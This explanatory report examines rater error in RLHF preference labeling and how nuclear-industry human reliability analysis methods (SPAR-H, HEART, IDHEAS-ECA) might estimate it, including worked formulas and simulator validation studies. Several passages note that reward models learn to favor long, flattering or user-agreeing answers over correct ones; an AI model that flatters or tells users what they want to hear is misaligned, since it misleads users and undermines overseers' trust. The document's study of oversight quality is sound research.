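# Modeling Annotator Error in Human Feedback with Human Reliability Analysis

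## How people rate AI outputs, and how engineers study human error

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots pay people, called raters (or annotators or labelers), to compare the systems' answers. A record of which of two answers a rater judged better is called a preference label, and the companies train their systems on these labels. Raters make mistakes, sometimes because they are rushed or tired and sometimes because the question is beyond their knowledge. Since the 1960s, engineers, mostly in nuclear power, have studied human error through human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for identifying how people can fail at a task and estimating how often they will. Whether these methods can predict and reduce raters' errors is an open question.

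### Preference labels and reward models

In a typical task, the rater reads a prompt and two responses from the model in training, then marks which response is better and sometimes by how much. Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes two common scales. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in its early work, has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference must still pick a side. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and record only which response was chosen, so a firm judgment and a near coin-flip look the same in the training data. Meta tried to use preference strength when it trained Llama 2, by training for a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the rater's preference was strong, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 after seeing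 little benefit at scale.

The label is also relative. Both responses may be wrong, and a rater who picks the less wrong one has done the job properly.

Most of this work goes through outside vendors. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 in which the vendor delivers a new batch of labels each week for about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, because the first weeks are spent calibrating the work. The written instructions can run to many pages of priorities and corner cases. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, are among the few that are public. There is much less guidance on designing the rating screen, which Lambert calls "more of an art than a science" because hardly anyone has studied how small changes to it alter what raters choose.

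The labels then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

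If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a chance of about 0.73 that a rater prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same chance, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training works in reverse, from known labels to unknown scores, by adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert shows in *Lecture 2*, the penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. Training on a label favoring B raises B's score and lowers A's, whether or not the rater was right. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the AI system itself toward responses that score highly, with a second penalty for moving too far from the starting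 model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the system directly on the labeled pairs, so it learns from the same labels, including the mistaken ones.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", allows for raters who disagree with each other or with themselves, but it accounts for disagreement only by how close the two responses are in score. It has no term for how much time the rater had or how many comparisons they had already made that day.

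### How much feedback still comes from people

AI models have largely taken over the rating, so human raters' errors matter less than they otherwise would. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback became the default after some early argument over whether it worked at all.

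Human labels are still used, though. Academic studies find that AI labels work about as well, yet the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the labels for the latest models came from humans, and no study has shown where human labels are better than AI labels across all kinds of task. No openly released model comes with a complete set of human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

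Some later research suggests giving the hard comparisons to people and the rest to AI raters. If companies do this, people will label fewer comparisons, but those comparisons will be harder on average, so the error rate per human label will probably rise.

### Random and systematic error

How much an error rate matters depends on whether the errors share a direction. Averaging many labels reduces random error, which has no consistent direction, but it does not remove systematic error, which is in the same direction across labels or raters.

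Suppose five raters compare responses A and B, and A is better. If each rater independently misreads or misclicks 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if B is long and confident and contains a mistake that only a specialist would notice, each rater might have a 70% chance of choosing it. The majority would then pick B about 84% of the time, and adding more raters would raise that percentage. A reward model trained on the individual labels would learn to score B about 0.85 above A, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 70% chance of B being preferred, and more labels of the same kind would not correct this.

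Human raters make systematic errors. Lambert notes that they give too much weight to the opening of a response and favor answers that are longer, flatter the user, or agree with the user's stated beliefs. These biases fit poorly with a rule of thumb Lambert also repeats, that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while AI preference data is the reverse. The rule comes from informal talk in the early debates over AI feedback. If it were fully accurate, human error would be mostly random, and buying more labels would fix it. As a result of the biases, according to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, reward models often weigh length and agreement with the user more heavily than factual correctness. The paper attributes much of this to unreliable feedback, which it traces to gaps in raters' knowledge, limits on their resources, and cognitive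 bias.

### Scalable oversight and the Alignment Project's question

As AI systems improve, raters lack more of the knowledge they need to judge the outputs. A rater may have to judge a program without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people correctly judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. These methods generally break a hard judgment into easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, a second AI model might help the rater check a response. In a method called debate, two strong models argue opposite sides and the rater decides which is right. A person still gives the final verdict, so each method works only as well as that person judges under the conditions it creates.

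The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has included this problem in a funded research agenda. *The Alignment Project*, from the Institute, describes an international fund, launched in 2025, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. *Cognitive Science*, the Institute's description of one part of the fund's research agenda, sets out the problem under the heading "Systematic human error". Human judgments train AI models, and people could introduce systematic error into that training through limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning, moral blind spots and other causes. The problem is how developers can design the rating process to let through as little of this error as possible.

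In the agenda's setup, an AI model produces text, code or actions. Each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. One or more people state preferences about the outputs, perhaps with a level of confidence. The model has more knowledge of the task than they do, and any AI assistants they have are also weaker than the model. These preferences then shape the model. The aim is a model whose outputs are actually good, not just attractive to the people judging them.

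Several of the agenda's narrower questions concern working conditions. One is whether giving raters more time to reflect would help enough to make up for collecting fewer labels. The answer may vary by item, since in theory people should decide quickly on very hard choices as well as very easy ones. Others are whether raters ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it uncritically, and whether discussion before rating would improve the labels. Other questions concern how to use the labels afterward, such as whether to give less weight to raters who report low confidence or whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

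Much depends here on the assumption that outputs have a true quality. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as with two short poems about a goldfish. A rater who prefers one poem on Monday and the other on Tuesday is inconsistent, but it's hard to say which choice was wrong. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) points out that RLHF also assumes that people have preferences about the outputs and that the rating task reveals them, but researchers have put most of their effort into later steps, such as better reward models. The idea of rater "error" suits only some preference data, such as comparisons of two programs or two factual answers, and hardly applies to comparisons of two poems.

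### Human reliability analysis

HRA needs the same kind of standard, because analysts cannot estimate how often a task fails until they define failure. In a nuclear plant, the definition is usually clear. To assess the risk of an accident, analysts trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor and estimate how likely each one is. For pumps and valves, they can base these estimates on failure records. Many sequences also depend on whether an operator notices an alarm, understands it and starts a backup system in time, so leaving operators out of the calculation would mean assuming that they never fail.

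The human error probability is the chance that a person fails a defined task under stated conditions. A value of 0.01 means one expected failure per hundred attempts. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems* cites a very broad 1990 definition by Alan Swain, one of the field's founders, which counts any method of estimating human reliability as human reliability analysis (HRA). Analysts use these methods to investigate past events and to assess risks in advance, mostly in industries where a mistake could cause a major accident.

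The first generation of human reliability analysis methods appeared between the 1960s and the mid-1980s. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) criticizes them for relying heavily on expert judgment and on operators' visible behavior, with little attention to how operators thought. Later methods try to model that thinking as well. This matters for raters because their visible behavior is little more than reading and clicking.

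HRA methods in use today include HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005) recount in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Idaho National Laboratory built the first version of SPAR-H in 1994 and revised it in 1999 after field trials. NRC staff have used it to decide how serious an inspection finding is and to search operating records for events that could have led to a severe accident. SPAR-H helps regulators rank problems, and a ranking can be useful even when the probabilities behind it are rough.

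The performance-shaping factor (PSF), a condition that makes error more or less likely, is the idea that applies most readily to rating. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) lists the 20 PSFs in the NRC's IDHEAS data in four groups. Environmental factors include noise, heat and poor visibility, and system factors include interface design. Personnel factors include staffing, training and written instructions. Task factors include how familiar the situation is, how good the information is, and how often interruptions occur. Resistance to physical movement, which is also listed, has little relevance to comparing text on a screen, but most of the other factors have an obvious counterpart in a rater's work. To quantify such conditions, the NRC has collected human error data from an extensive review of published research.

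PSFs also direct attention to things an organization can change. US nuclear regulation has stressed workplace design since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* notes that the licensing rule the NRC completed in 2026 requires plant designs to reflect current human factors principles. The same approach to rating would mean looking at the screen, the instructions and the length of the shift before blaming the rater.

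One mismatch with the Alignment Project's question is that a human error probability measures how often people fail, but not whether their errors favor one kind of answer. In the five-rater example, an error probability of 0.2 was nearly harmless because the mistakes were independent. The same probability would do far more damage if every mistake favored the longer answer.

No published study appears to have fitted a human reliability model to preference data. The closest work is *KRAIL* (2024), which uses language models to help carry out HRA, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. The latter applies human factors research to the people who oversee AI systems and treats their oversight as one layer of risk management. So nobody has yet measured how much a short deadline or a cluttered screen multiplies the error rate in a preference comparison.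 For now, the evidence has to come from studies of operators in simulators, experiments on raters, the records of annotation projects, and trials of scalable oversight with human judges.

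## How human reliability analysis calculates the chance of error

HRA methods usually calculate an error probability by starting from a base rate, the usual failure rate for a given kind of task, and raising or lowering it to suit the conditions. SPAR-H, HEART and IDHEAS-ECA all follow this pattern, but they sort tasks differently and combine conditions differently. How they combine conditions hardly matters when only one is unfavorable, but when three or four are, as with a tired rater hurrying through two long technical answers, one method's estimate can be several times another's.

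### SPAR-H: two base rates and eight conditions

SPAR-H starts from a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis means all the thinking in a task, from working out why a reactor is losing pressure to simply deciding to act. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button or turning a dial. Because people rarely act without some thought, *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to assume that a task involves both and to justify leaving either one out.

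The analyst then rates eight PSFs: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Ergonomics covers the layout of displays and controls and the quality of the information on them. Fitness for duty covers illness, fatigue and personal distractions. Work processes is a catch-all for communication, supervision and planning. Each PSF has several levels, and each level has a multiplier. The nominal level, for ordinary conditions, has a multiplier of 1 and so changes nothing. The 2005 manual by Gertman and colleagues gives these multipliers for diagnosis:

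| PSF | Worse than nominal | Nominal | Better than nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate: 10 | 1 | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Complexity | Moderate: 2; high: 5 | 1 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
| Ergonomics | Poor: 10; missing or misleading: 50 | 1 | Good: 0.5 |

Available time also has an "inadequate" level, for when people cannot finish in the time they have. This level has no multiplier, and the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1. The other levels depend on the margin between the time people have and the time they need. Whaley and colleagues define barely adequate time as no margin and nominal time as a small margin. With extra time, the margin is larger but still shorter than the time needed, and with expansive time it is longer than the time needed. For diagnosis, extra time must also come to more than 30 minutes, so on a literal reading someone with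 ten minutes for a two-minute judgment would get no credit for the generous deadline. Whaley and colleagues warn against applying this limit too literally.

The analyst multiplies the base rate by all eight multipliers. If time is barely adequate and everything else is nominal, the chance of a failed diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The analyst does the same for the action and adds the two results. With a nominal action, the total is about 0.101. When the two probabilities are large, the analyst also subtracts their product to avoid double-counting cases in which both parts fail.

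Much of the skill is in deciding which PSFs to rate. Whaley and colleagues want analysts to move a PSF away from nominal only if they know enough about it and it drives performance in the task. A PSF the analyst knows nothing about gets a multiplier of 1, the same as a PSF rated nominal, so the final probability is the same whether the analyst found the training adequate or never found out what training people had.

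Analysts must also avoid counting one problem twice. A complicated task takes longer, so an analyst might penalize it for complexity and again for lack of time. Whaley and colleagues allow both penalties only when each reflects a separate difficulty. They treat the feeling of being rushed as a form of stress, and reserve the available-time PSF for the minutes actually available. But an analyst who has already penalized a tight deadline under available time should add little for it under stress.

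Multiplying can give impossible answers. Suppose a diagnosis is highly complex (5), the time is barely adequate (10) and the display is poor (10). The result is 0.01 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 5, and no probability can exceed 1. When three or more PSFs are adverse, the 2005 manual therefore has analysts use a different formula:

P = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

N is the base rate and C is the product of all the multipliers. In the example, C is 500, so P is 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83.

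The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. A base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 99, which is a probability of 500/599, again about 0.83. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. The Bradley-Terry formula also multiplies odds, since each extra point of difference between two responses' scores makes the odds of choosing the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as large.

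Switching between formulas can make a harder task appear safer. When only the short time and the poor display are adverse, the analyst multiplies and gets 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, which means certain failure. If the same task is also highly complex, the third adverse PSF triggers the correction, which lowers the estimate to 0.83. Whaley and colleagues apply the correction when the result would exceed 1, but the result with two PSFs is exactly 1, so their rule doesn't change it. Using the correction every time would remove the problem, giving estimates of 0.50 with two adverse PSFs and 0.83 with three.

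Very low results need a limit too, and Whaley and colleagues suggest that no single error probability should fall below 0.00001. They point out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour. If an analyst calculates an operator's chance of error as one in a million, the calculation leaves out the operator's sudden death, which is just as likely. The smaller the calculated probability, the more of these unlikely causes matter. SPAR-H also has a step for dependence, in which the analyst raises the probability of an error if an earlier error makes it more likely.

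In *Modification of the SPAR-H Method to Support HRA for Level 2 PSA*, St. Germain, Boring and colleagues adapted SPAR-H to accidents in which the reactor core is already damaged. They kept the multipliers but removed the levels that would be unrealistic in such an accident, so analysts can no longer rate stress as nominal, experience as high or a diagnosis as obvious. Someone adapting SPAR-H to annotation could likewise start by identifying which levels could apply to a rater, although the existing multipliers would still come from nuclear plants.

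### HEART: nine kinds of task and 38 conditions

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, has a finer set of base rates. Jerry Williams, a human factors specialist, proposed it in 1985 for use in any industry. The analyst begins by matching the job to one of nine generic task types, each with its own failure rate. The rates range from 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed with no real idea of the consequences, to 0.00002 for responding to a system that has automatic supervision. Complex tasks that need a high level of understanding and skill have a rate of 0.16. The rate is 0.09 for fairly simple tasks done quickly or with scant attention, and 0.02 for routine, well-practiced, rapid tasks that need little skill.

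This first choice can affect the estimate more than any later step. Judging similar items all day is routine in form but may be complex in content. Classifying it as complex instead of routine raises the estimated chance of error eightfold, before the analyst considers working conditions.

HEART's PSFs go by the name of error-producing conditions. There are 38 of them in the original method, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity can raise the error rate up to 17 times and shortage of time up to 11 times, while ill health raises it only about 1.2 times. Conditions are seldom at their worst, so the analyst judges how strongly each one applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is:

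P = G × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

G is the rate for the task type, E is the maximum multiplier for a condition, and A is the analyst's judgment of how strongly the condition applies. The bracket equals 1 when A is 0, so the condition has no effect, and it equals E when A is 1.

For example, a routine task might have a base rate of 0.02 and be done under some time pressure, with instructions that do not quite match the screen. The analyst sets A at 0.2 for shortage of time, so its bracket is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3. Inconsistent displays and procedures have a maximum multiplier of 3 in a recent revision, and the analyst sets A at 0.5 for them, which gives a bracket of 2. The result is 0.02 × 3 × 2 = 0.12. A second analyst who set A at 0.6 for shortage of time would get a bracket of 7 and a result of 0.28. There is no way to tell from the formula which analyst is right,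 because A is a judgment and has no unit of measurement. If the product exceeds 1, the analyst treats failure as certain.

HEART's sliding scale has an advantage over SPAR-H's fixed levels because an analyst can use it to record a slight worsening in conditions. In SPAR-H, time for diagnosis is either nominal or barely adequate, and the estimated chance of error jumps tenfold between the two. The sliding scale would suit a rating project deciding, for instance, between limits of four and five minutes per comparison.

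### IDHEAS-ECA: dividing a task by the kind of thinking that fails

The newest of the three methods comes from the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a manual from 2022. Instead of giving the whole task one base rate, the analyst divides it into critical tasks, meaning steps that must succeed for the whole to succeed. For each step, the analyst then asks which of five cognitive failure modes could occur:

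- failure of detection, such as missing an alarm or misreading a number
- failure of understanding, such as drawing the wrong conclusion from correct readings
- failure of decision-making, such as choosing the wrong strategy
- failure of action execution, such as turning the wrong valve
- failure of coordination between teams.

The analyst includes only the failure modes that apply to the task, and for each one assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Failure of understanding, for example, means that people misunderstood information they had correctly detected. This assumption keeps the analyst from counting a missed number twice, as both a failure of detection and a failure of understanding.

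The division is useful because the same condition can affect one kind of thinking far more than another. In the NRC's tables, a non-routine task that people seldom perform has a base error probability of 0.005 for detection but 0.05 for understanding and for decision-making. Physical demands have no effect on any of the three. A single base rate for the task would hide such differences, which can help show whether to fix the display or the training.

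For each failure mode, the analyst takes the base probability from three PSFs: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each of these has its own probability in the tables, and the analyst combines them as separate ways of failing:

P_base = 1 − (1 − P_familiarity) × (1 − P_information) × (1 − P_complexity)

Even if all three are in good order, the tables set a minimum error rate of 0.0001 for detection and action, and 0.001 for the other modes. The NRC considers these the lowest rates that a team with supervision and peer checking can achieve, so someone working alone would probably make errors more often.

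One entry under familiarity is close to the idea of systematic error. It sets the base probability of failed understanding or decision-making at 0.026 when people are biased toward the wrong strategy or have a mistaken picture of how things work. But the output is only a probability of failure and does not show which wrong answer the bias favors.

The other 17 PSFs, among them interface design, training, interruptions and time pressure, adjust the base probability through weights. A weight is the error rate with the condition present divided by the error rate without it, so a weight of 3 means three times as many errors. The analyst adds up the excess of each weight over 1:

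P_mode = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

R is the recovery factor, which is normally 1. Suppose someone has complete information but must make sense of a situation that is non-routine (0.05) and somewhat complex (say 0.01). The base is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.06. With weights of 3 for a poor display and 2 for interruptions, the bracket is 1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4, so the probability of misunderstanding is about 0.24.

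Unlike SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA has no multipliers below 1. Good training, for example, helps by removing an adverse condition, such as unfamiliarity with the situation. Good conditions can therefore reduce the estimate to the base probability for a well-run task, but no lower.

**Recovery.** The recovery factor accounts for errors that people catch and correct in time. In the example, a factor of 2 would halve the probability of misunderstanding from 0.24 to 0.12. The NRC permits a factor above 1 only if people can go back and redo the failed step, a cue reveals the mistake, someone is responsible for watching for that cue, and enough time remains to act on it. The manual gives no standard values because the chance of recovery depends so much on the situation.

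It also warns against giving credit for recovery too freely. The studies behind the tables mostly involved people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it, so the base probabilities and weights already include some recovery. And a check made under the same conditions as the original error is likely to fail for the same reason.

In a power plant, the equipment often alerts operators to their mistakes. If an operator starts the wrong pump, the water level keeps falling and another alarm sounds. A rater who chooses the wrong preference label gets no such warning and moves on to the next pair. Unless a project adds a review step that can expose the mistake, the recovery factor for a label should stay at 1.

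### Running out of time and making mistakes in a hurry

The failure modes give the probability of error when there is enough time to finish. IDHEAS-ECA has a separate probability for not finishing. A single PSF for time would combine these two ways of failing, even though people can run out of time without making a mistake, and people under pressure can get the answer wrong with minutes to spare.

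To find the probability of running out of time, P_t, the analyst describes both the time available and the time required as ranges of possible values with different likelihoods. P_t is the chance that the time required turns out to be longer than the time available:

P_t = P(T_required > T_available)

This calculation assumes a normal working pace without complications. Time pressure, by contrast, is one of the PSFs that raise the probability of a mistake, P_c. The analyst combines the two in the same way as other separate causes of failure:

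P = 1 − (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_t)

If P_c is 0.12 and P_t is 0.05, the total is about 0.16.

The slowest people largely determine P_t. In nuclear simulators, most crews take a similar time but a few take much longer, so the NRC recommends modeling the time required with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail toward high values. Suppose the time required for a task follows this distribution, with a median of four minutes and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. About 8% of attempts would exceed a fixed limit of eight minutes, even though that is twice the median, and about 21% would exceed a limit of six minutes.

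The distinction also affects the remedy. A longer time limit reduces P_t directly, but it does less to reduce P_c if people still feel hurried, perhaps because their pay depends on how many items they complete. On a rating platform, running out of time may leave a missing label, which is easy to notice, whereas a hurried mistake looks like any other label. If the platform requires a label before time runs out, raters who would have left the item blank guess instead, and nobody can tell those guesses from hurried mistakes afterward.

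### Multiplying and adding

SPAR-H and HEART multiply the effects of different conditions, while IDHEAS-ECA adds them. If the base rate is 0.01, a poor display raises errors tenfold and task complexity raises them fivefold, then multiplying gives 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5, while adding gives 0.01 × (1 + 9 + 4) = 0.14. This example treats both conditions as ordinary adjustments for comparison, although IDHEAS-ECA would put complexity into the base probability.

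Both methods give 0.1 for the display alone and 0.05 for the complexity alone. Their results are also close when the effects are small, as when multipliers of 1.2 and 1.1 combine to 1.32 by multiplication and 1.3 by addition. But in the first example, a third condition with a multiplier of 10 would raise the product to 5, which is impossible for a probability, and the sum only to 0.23. Addition can also give a result above 1 if the base rate is high enough, but much less easily.

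The choice between multiplying and adding changes the estimated benefit of an improvement. If a company replaces the poor display with a good ordinary one, both methods put the new error rate at 0.05, but the change prevents 45 errors in every hundred attempts by multiplication and nine by addition. Multiplying makes each condition more harmful when others are present, so fixing one prevents more errors in a bad workplace than in a good one, whereas adding makes the benefit the same in both.

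*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) calls HEART an "additive factors method", which can confuse readers because the standard formula multiplies the adjusted conditions together.

Experiments are needed to show which rule is closer to how people behave. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) repeats a caution from the method's own documentation that the effects may not really multiply and that the PSFs may not act independently. An experiment could test the rules for a particular pair of conditions by comparing four groups: one with neither condition, two with one condition each, and one with both. Studies that vary one condition at a time cannot distinguish the two rules, because both predict the same results for a single condition.

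### Where the numbers come from

Most of SPAR-H's numbers come from an older nuclear method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and a colleague described in a 1983 handbook. Boring and Blackman traced the connections because the SPAR-H manual had not explained them clearly. The rate of 0.01 for diagnosis is THERP's estimate for a control-room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose a problem. The rate of 0.001 for action has two sources. One is a 1975 reactor safety study's estimate for operating a switch by mistake, and the other is a set of similar THERP figures for slips such as misreading a digital display.

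SPAR-H's multipliers for available time are ratios between THERP's figures. In THERP, the chance of a failed diagnosis is 0.1 after 20 minutes, 0.01 after 30 minutes and 0.001 after an hour. Dividing each by 0.01 gives the multipliers 10, 1 and 0.1. THERP's figures are for trained crews interpreting alarms, and there is no particular reason why the same ratios should hold for someone who has three minutes instead of five to compare two essays.

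Where THERP had nothing suitable, the developers used their judgment. For the 1995 version, they found little evidence on how much illness or exhaustion raises the error rate, so they chose a cautious multiplier of 25 for people unfit for duty. They gave poor teamwork a multiplier of 10 because they thought it resembled poor training or missing procedures. In 1999 they added more levels for conditions that improve performance. THERP had no ready way to account for such conditions, and Boring and Blackman report that the developers inferred the values for these levels too.

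HEART draws on a wider range of work. To update it, Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and online sources. They kept only studies with at least ten people in each condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable counts of errors, which excluded studies that measured only reaction time. This left 180 papers. For each condition, they looked at where the results clustered, used their judgment about outliers, and estimated the worst case.

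The reviewers left 32 of the 38 original multipliers unchanged and revised six. The multiplier for high emotional stress rose from 1.3 to 2, and the one for inconsistent displays and procedures rose from 1.2 to 3. They also added distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day. The reviewers kept a multiplier even when they found no new evidence about it, so the number left unchanged is weaker support for the originals than it seems. The revised figure for having an unnecessary extra person present rests on two older studies and a newer one, in which learner drivers failed their test more often with another candidate in the car. Williams also had an interest in the outcome, as the inventor of HEART and the owner of a company that helped pay for the review.

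Bell and Williams estimate that time pressure multiplies the error rate by about 11 and boredom by about 1.4, but they are more confident in the ranking of the conditions than in the exact size of each effect. They list work with little intrinsic meaning among the conditions that need more research. This gap matters for studying raters, who may spend a whole shift comparing answers to other people's questions.

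IDHEAS-ECA has the most systematic basis in data. The NRC derived the method's base probabilities and weights from IDHEAS-DATA, its database of human error data. But some weights are placeholders. When studies described a condition as harmful but gave no numbers, the NRC entered a weight of 1.1. When studies measured worse performance in a form that nobody could convert into error rates, it entered 1.2. A weight of 1.1 may therefore mean that nobody has measured the effect, which could be much larger than 10%. Analysts who treat the weight as a measurement will probably underestimate the effects of the least-studied conditions.

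The NRC and its partners have examined how well these numbers predict real errors by comparing several methods' predictions with the performance of crews in a simulator. For raters, the definition of a weight may be more useful than the published values, because it requires only two error rates, one with a condition present and one without. A company that mixes comparisons with known answers into its raters' work could randomly vary the time limit or the screen layout, count the errors, and calculate its own weights.

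## How well the predictions match observed errors

HRA estimates usually fall within a factor of ten of the true error rate, but they tend to be too low for the hardest tasks. Two teams can also apply the same method to the same task and get very different numbers. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear power, where serious errors are so rare that few have been observed.

### Checking estimates against known error rates

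In 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI by comparing assessors' estimates with known error probabilities. JHEDI is a quick screening method that is not publicly available. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, with a range of 60% to 87%, according to *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a later study that applied HEART to medication errors. Bell and Holroyd's *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (2009), written for Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that no technique did better than the others and that all three were reasonably accurate.

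A factor of ten is a generous standard, though. If the true probability is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 passes. That may be close enough to show which rare failures in a reactor deserve attention. But if raters get 20% of comparisons wrong, the same standard would accept any estimate from 2% to 100%.

### Predicting how crews would perform

A harder test is to predict failures before they happen. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the first major attempt, at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each worked through four simulated accidents of two types. One type was a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive coolant leak out of the reactor circuit. The other was a loss of feedwater, the water that steam generators need to carry heat away. Each type had a basic version and a complex one, in which some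 instruments also failed.

Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions covering 15 tasks. The staff who analyzed the crews' performance did not know the predictions, and the group assessing the predictions saw the crews' results only after it had finished reviewing the teams' work.

Crews failed much more often in the complicated versions. Every crew identified and isolated the leaking steam generator in the basic version, but 7 of the 14 failed to do so when the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. In the basic feedwater accident, all 10 crews with usable data started emergency cooling in time to keep the steam generators from drying out, but 7 of them started it too late in the complex version.

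Even without the highest and lowest estimates, predictions for a single task differed by up to a factor of about 100 in the tube-rupture accidents and by a factor of ten or slightly more in the feedwater accidents. No method was consistently high or low, so regulators cannot treat any of them as a cautious upper limit.

One team used ASEP, a shortened version of THERP. These are some of its predictions, next to what the crews did:

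| Task | Crews that failed | Predicted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tube-rupture task | All | 0.025 |
| Lower the reactor pressure quickly, complex version | 2 of 14 | 0.025 |
| Lower the reactor pressure quickly, basic version | 1 of 14 | 0.004 |
| Start emergency cooling before core damage, after starting too late to prevent dryout | 0 of 7 | 0.312 |

The three tube-rupture predictions are too low because the team assumed that crews had finished diagnosing the problem once they opened the right written procedure, and then only had to carry out the steps. The crews actually kept interpreting readings and making decisions as they worked through the procedure. When the same team included diagnosis in its analysis of the feedwater accidents, it identified many more of the crews' actual difficulties. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with raters by assuming that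 detailed instructions reduce judging to following steps.

The prediction in the last row, for the seven crews that had missed the earlier deadline, is too high. All seven recovered before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams of analysts had raised their estimates under a standard rule for dependence. The NRC concluded that analysts had paid too much attention to fixed features, such as whether the same crew was at work, and too little to the new information the crew received as the accident developed.

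These comparisons are a weak test of the predictions for easier tasks. When none of 14 crews fails, the 90% range for the true probability of failure runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so two predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand can both fit the result. The evidence is much stronger for tasks that many crews failed, and many of the methods predicted too few failures on those tasks. Those results are more relevant to rating, where errors are common.

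### Disagreement between analysts using the same method

In the Halden study, SPAR-H was the only method that two teams used. Both teams had the same manual, but only one underestimated the most difficult tasks. Liao explains in *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* that, for the other methods, it was often hard to tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or from the people using it.

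Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, therefore had nine teams apply four methods, with at least two teams per method. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train in the simulator and interview the trainers. All four crews in the study failed the hardest of the four tasks, and three failed the next hardest. No crew failed the other two, although a simulator problem kept one crew from attempting the easiest.

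The teams ranked the tasks by difficulty more accurately than they estimated the probability of error on each. Most gave lower probabilities to the easier tasks, which matched the crews' performance. But the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of roughly 10 to 30 for most tasks, and by about 1,000 for the easiest, a routine tube rupture. With every method except ASEP, teams appear to have underestimated the probability of error on the hardest task.

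The two SPAR-H teams' analyses show how such gaps arise. In one scenario, an instrument gave a misleading reading of the water flow. One team treated this as a complexity problem, for which the largest multiplier is 5, while the other treated it as a display problem, for which the largest is 50. Forester and colleagues considered both choices reasonable. On the routine tube rupture, one team rated the diagnosis as obvious, with a multiplier of 0.1, and the other rated it as highly complex, with a multiplier of 5. That difference alone changed the diagnosis estimate fiftyfold. The "highly complex" rating was hard to justify, because crews often train for this accident.

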